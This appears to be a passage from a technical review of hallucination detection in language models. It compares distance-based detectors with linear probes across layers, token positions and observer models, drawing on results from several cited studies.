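In one sense, information about an error is almost guaranteed to be present in the hidden states. The hidden states of all tokens at one layer determine those at the next, so later layers, taken together, can't contain anything about the text that the input vectors lack. They use the knowledge in the model's weights to derive more from the same text. When a detector does better at a deeper layer, the layers in between have made the information easier to read or moved it to the position that the detector reads. The usual middle-layer peak of ATMD, the average per-token distance, therefore reflects what a distance can detect at each depth.

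Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make a similar distinction between available and usable information. They describe four points at which a detector can observe a model: the updates that each layer's components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the probabilities for the next token, and the distribution of meanings across possible answers. Each determines the next, and each step loses information. Converting hidden states to probabilities, for instance, discards the length of the vector. If a correct answer and a wrong one have hidden states that differ only in length, no method that reads only the probabilities can distinguish them.

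The same reasoning applies to a distance score, which reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to one. If a true statement and a false one get the same score, no threshold or regression applied to that score can separate them, even if their hidden states lie on opposite sides of the mean.

### Three standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions

High dimensions make this loss much worse. If the hidden states of correct tokens follow the reference Gaussian exactly in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, their MD averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 4096}\approx 90$. An error that moves a token by three standard deviations along one direction shifts the score of a probe aligned with that direction by three standard deviations, but it adds only 3² = 9 to the MD, about 0.1 of the MD's standard deviation.

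| Detector | Signal in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe along the error's direction | 3 | 0.98 |
| MD in 50 dimensions that include it | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| MD in all 4,096 dimensions | 0.1 | 0.53 |

To raise the full MD by one standard deviation, the error would have to move the token by three standard deviations in each of ten directions, or by 9.5 in a single direction. Averaging over tokens helps only if the error affects many of them. If noise is independent across tokens, the signal in ATMD grows to one standard deviation when all 100 tokens of a response have the shift, but is only 0.04 standard deviations when four do.

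Compressing the hidden states before fitting the density can recover much of the error signal, but only if the compression keeps the direction that carries it. The regression in SATMD can't isolate that direction, because it weights each layer's distance, which already sums over every direction.

Probes can also miss information that the hidden states contain. In *Grounding Probes*, a logistic regression on all 5,120 coordinates of Qwen2.5 14B's averaged hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on the test data. Compressing the same vectors to 512 components raised the test result to 0.894, and stronger regularisation without compression worked just as well. How a probe is fitted can therefore matter more than which layer it uses. In a separate comparison, using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078, which is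 less than the 0.093 gained through compression.

### What hidden states add to the output

Liang and colleagues measured how much each observation point adds to a detector that already has the others. They asked three models 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The first probe used features describing the meanings of 20 sampled answers and the model's main answer. Later probes added output probabilities, then the hidden state of the final answer token at layer 17, and finally measurements of attention and layer updates. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

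| Features | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct: TriviaQA | PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B: TriviaQA | PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B base: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.796 |
| Plus output probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.800 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.797 |
| Plus attention and layer updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.800 |

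The hidden state added 0.024 and 0.036 on the open-ended questions for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but at most 0.008 for the other two models. These gains understate the information in hidden states, because much of it is also in the probabilities and sampled answers. The most useful gains came on errors the model made with high confidence, where output probabilities help least.

Adding a set of features lowered the AUROC in two places in the table. Extra features can't remove information, so either the probe used the available information less effectively or the difference is noise.

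Liang and colleagues also ran an established uncertainty score at each observation point, and no score beat the corresponding probe. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers differ, fell to chance on MMLU because one-letter answers produced nearly identical hidden states. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had correctness labels and additional features. The comparison also includes no density detector and covers only one position and one layer.

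They also split the final token's hidden state into directions that strongly affect the output probabilities and directions that barely affect them. The weak part covers only 134 of Llama's 4,096 directions and 145 of Qwen's 3,584. A probe on the weak part alone predicted correctness well, but adding the weak part to the strong part brought almost no improvement. The two parts carry much the same information about correctness, so a probe that works on one part doesn't show that the signal is only there.

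Layers may overlap in the same way. The span detector in *External Observers May See More Clearly* reads the layers where the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated tokens differ most in direction. When the researchers used a random set of layers instead, a simple classifier's F1 score for finding the start of a hallucination rose from 0.35 to 0.44. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are real errors with the share of errors found. But AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, and the researchers tried only one random set. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that hallucinations originate in the selected layers.

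### Errors built on familiar associations

Distance-based detectors may be unable to catch some errors, whichever layer they use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes associated hallucinations, which draw on real associations with the subject, from unassociated ones, which do not. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated hallucination because Obama built his career there.

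The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the tokens that named the person and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classified the error as associated. The table shows how well different detectors distinguished Llama's errors of each kind from its correct answers.

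| Detector | Associated (AUROC) | Unassociated (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In this study, the last token is the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Moving the probe from the subject to the last token raised AUROC by 0.04 for associated errors and 0.02 for unassociated ones. AUROC differed by about 0.25 between the two kinds of error at either position, so the kind of error mattered far more than the position. The gap was similar at Mistral's last token, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.92.

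The geometry of the last-token states explains the gap. For Llama's unassociated errors, the distance between their centre and that of the correct answers was slightly more than the two groups' average spreads combined. For associated errors, it was only 7% of the combined spread. A density detector will score a state that lies among those of correct answers as typical, however clean the reference data are. RMD has the same problem, because it also depends only on where the state lies. The probe's 0.69 shows that some difference remains, but a density detector can easily miss such a small shift among thousands of dimensions.

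Unassociated errors should be easier to detect with a distance, but even this isn't certain, because their last-token states are more tightly bunched than those of correct answers, which lowers MD. Suppose that correct answers have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions and unassociated errors a variance of 0.6. Scatter contributes 2,458 to the average MD of the errors, compared with 4,096 for correct answers. A gap of ten standard deviations between the centres adds only 100. A probe would separate the groups almost perfectly, yet the errors would look more normal than the correct answers by MD. The wide gap between the centres in the Llama data makes this reversal less likely there, but the researchers didn't fit a density to check.

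The choice of reference data could also reverse the ranking. Unassociated errors made up 60% of Llama's answers in this experiment, and correct answers only 29%. A density fitted to all the answers would treat the most common kind of error as normal.

Some of the overlap between associated errors and correct answers comes from how the errors are classified, because an error counts as associated only if it relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does. The researchers therefore ran a second check, corrupting the hidden states themselves. This affected associated errors and correct answers similarly.

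This weakness can be hard to see in overall results. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on unassociated errors would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. But associated errors were about 29% of the errors concerning the most popular subjects. Training one probe on both kinds of error also reduced its AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.

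### When another model does the reading

If an error signal depends on information stored in the generating model, another model should have trouble detecting it in the finished text. *Grounding Probes* tests this with "observer" models that read the source document, the question and the response without generating any text. With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, a single probe had AUROCs between 0.811 and 0.916 on responses from six generators, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outside users cannot access. Leaving one generator and all the evaluation prompts out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 on average.

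The probe detected statements that the supplied document doesn't support. Both the document and the response are in the text, so the observer can compare them without any information about the generator. The result shows that the observer's hidden states reflect the mismatch. The researchers didn't probe the generators' own states, so it's unclear whether those states also reflected the mismatch as the generators wrote their responses.

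Token position mattered for observers too. In cross-validation, probes on the average of the response tokens scored 0.733 to 0.803 at the selected layers, while probes on the second-to-last token scored 0.632 to 0.703 at its best layer. This fits the earlier point that averaged vectors may hold a signal that pooled MD misses.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* directly compares an observer with the generator at finding the first token of each hallucinated passage in Mistral 7B's answers. The classifiers use hidden states from either Mistral itself or SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives PR-AUC, for which the chance level is 0.005.

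| Classifier | Mistral's hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for valid spans | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules for valid spans | 0.043 | 0.079 |

Which source of hidden states works better depends on the classifier. The test data contained only 57 such tokens and the researchers trained each classifier once, so the sources are best treated as tied. Even a tie suggests that access to what the larger model had learned gave these classifiers little advantage.

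The two models' hidden states may still provide different information. The generator's states could reflect its unfamiliarity with a subject, while the observer's could reflect odd wording or a conflict with the document. A researcher could check by comparing a detector trained on both models' states with one trained on the observer's alone. Because adding any second model might help, the comparison should also include a detector trained on the observer's states and those of a third model. If the generator's states improve detection more than the third model's do, they probably contain information specific to the model that wrote the answer.

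Density detectors need the same test. If a distance computed from an observer's hidden states ranks errors just as well as one computed from the generator's, the score probably measures how unusual the text is. It would still be useful for finding errors, but it wouldn't reveal much about the information encoded in the generator's hidden states.

### Does the model use the signal?

A model's hidden states can contain information that a probe can read but the model's answers don't reflect. *Grounding Probes* asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported and used its probability of answering "Yes" as a score. This score's AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for probes on the same models' hidden states. The paper tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on the annotators'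 labels.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token substantially changed the output for correct answers and associated errors. The model clearly relies on those states to produce an answer. But the intervention changed the whole vector, so it can't show that the model uses any part of it as a warning of error.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. The model could learn to act on the distinction that probes could easily detect, but this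 doesn't show that it was using that distinction before fine-tuning.

A more direct test would shift a hidden state along a probe's direction, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the model hedged, refused or changed its answer, with random shifts of the same size as a control. Inference-Time Intervention, one of the methods that Liang and colleagues survey, steers the outputs of attention heads along probe directions in this way. The experiment is harder to design for a density detector because MD grows in every direction away from the mean. Moving a state towards the mean would lower its score but also erase much of what distinguishes one answer from another.

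### Separating position from what usually appears there

A position can seem to carry an error signal because of the words that usually appear there, such as names at exact-answer tokens or full stops at the end. To hold the word constant, a researcher could compare "Chicago" given as the birthplace of someone born there with "Chicago" given as the birthplace of someone born elsewhere. A broader check would use each token's identity, frequency and position to predict its distance, then test whether the unexplained part still correlates with errors.

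Distances may also drift during a response. Suppose that correct tokens have an average MD of 4,000 in the first 20 positions and 4,200 afterwards. An error-free response of 20 tokens then averages 4,000, and one of 100 tokens averages 4,160. The 160 difference is almost 18 times what the three-standard-deviation error adds to a single token's MD. Fitting a separate mean and covariance to each range of positions would remove much of this effect, and so would comparing errors only with correct tokens at similar positions.

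Response length needs its own control. On RAGTruth, length alone predicted unsupported responses with an AUROC of 0.664 overall and 0.712 on question answering, though it was close to chance on the other two tasks. *Grounding Probes* also compared only responses of similar length, and the AUROC of its best probe fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. The AUROC of density detectors could change more, because averaging token vectors makes their scores depend on length. Controlling for length could also help the detectors that ranked near the bottom in Agnimo and colleagues' benchmark, since differences in length can hide a signal as well as create one.

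Mixing responses from different generators has a larger effect on the same probe. Its AUROC was 0.894 across all responses, but averaged 0.857 when the researchers scored each generator separately. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral in 55.8%, so a detector can raise its AUROC on the combined responses by recognising which model wrote the text.

The strongest single control is to sample several answers to each question and compare correct and incorrect answers only within the same question. The subject's popularity and the question's difficulty would then be the same for both, and hidden states from before the answer couldn't help distinguish them. Sequence probability would still be a necessary baseline, because wrong answers may simply be less probable.

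Running both a linear probe and a distance on these pairs, at every position and layer of interest, would distinguish an absent error signal from one that the distance misses. If only the probe works, the signal is present but the distance can't detect it. If only the distance works, the errors may scatter in many directions, which a linear probe can't capture. If both fail, the signal may still be present in a form that neither method can detect.
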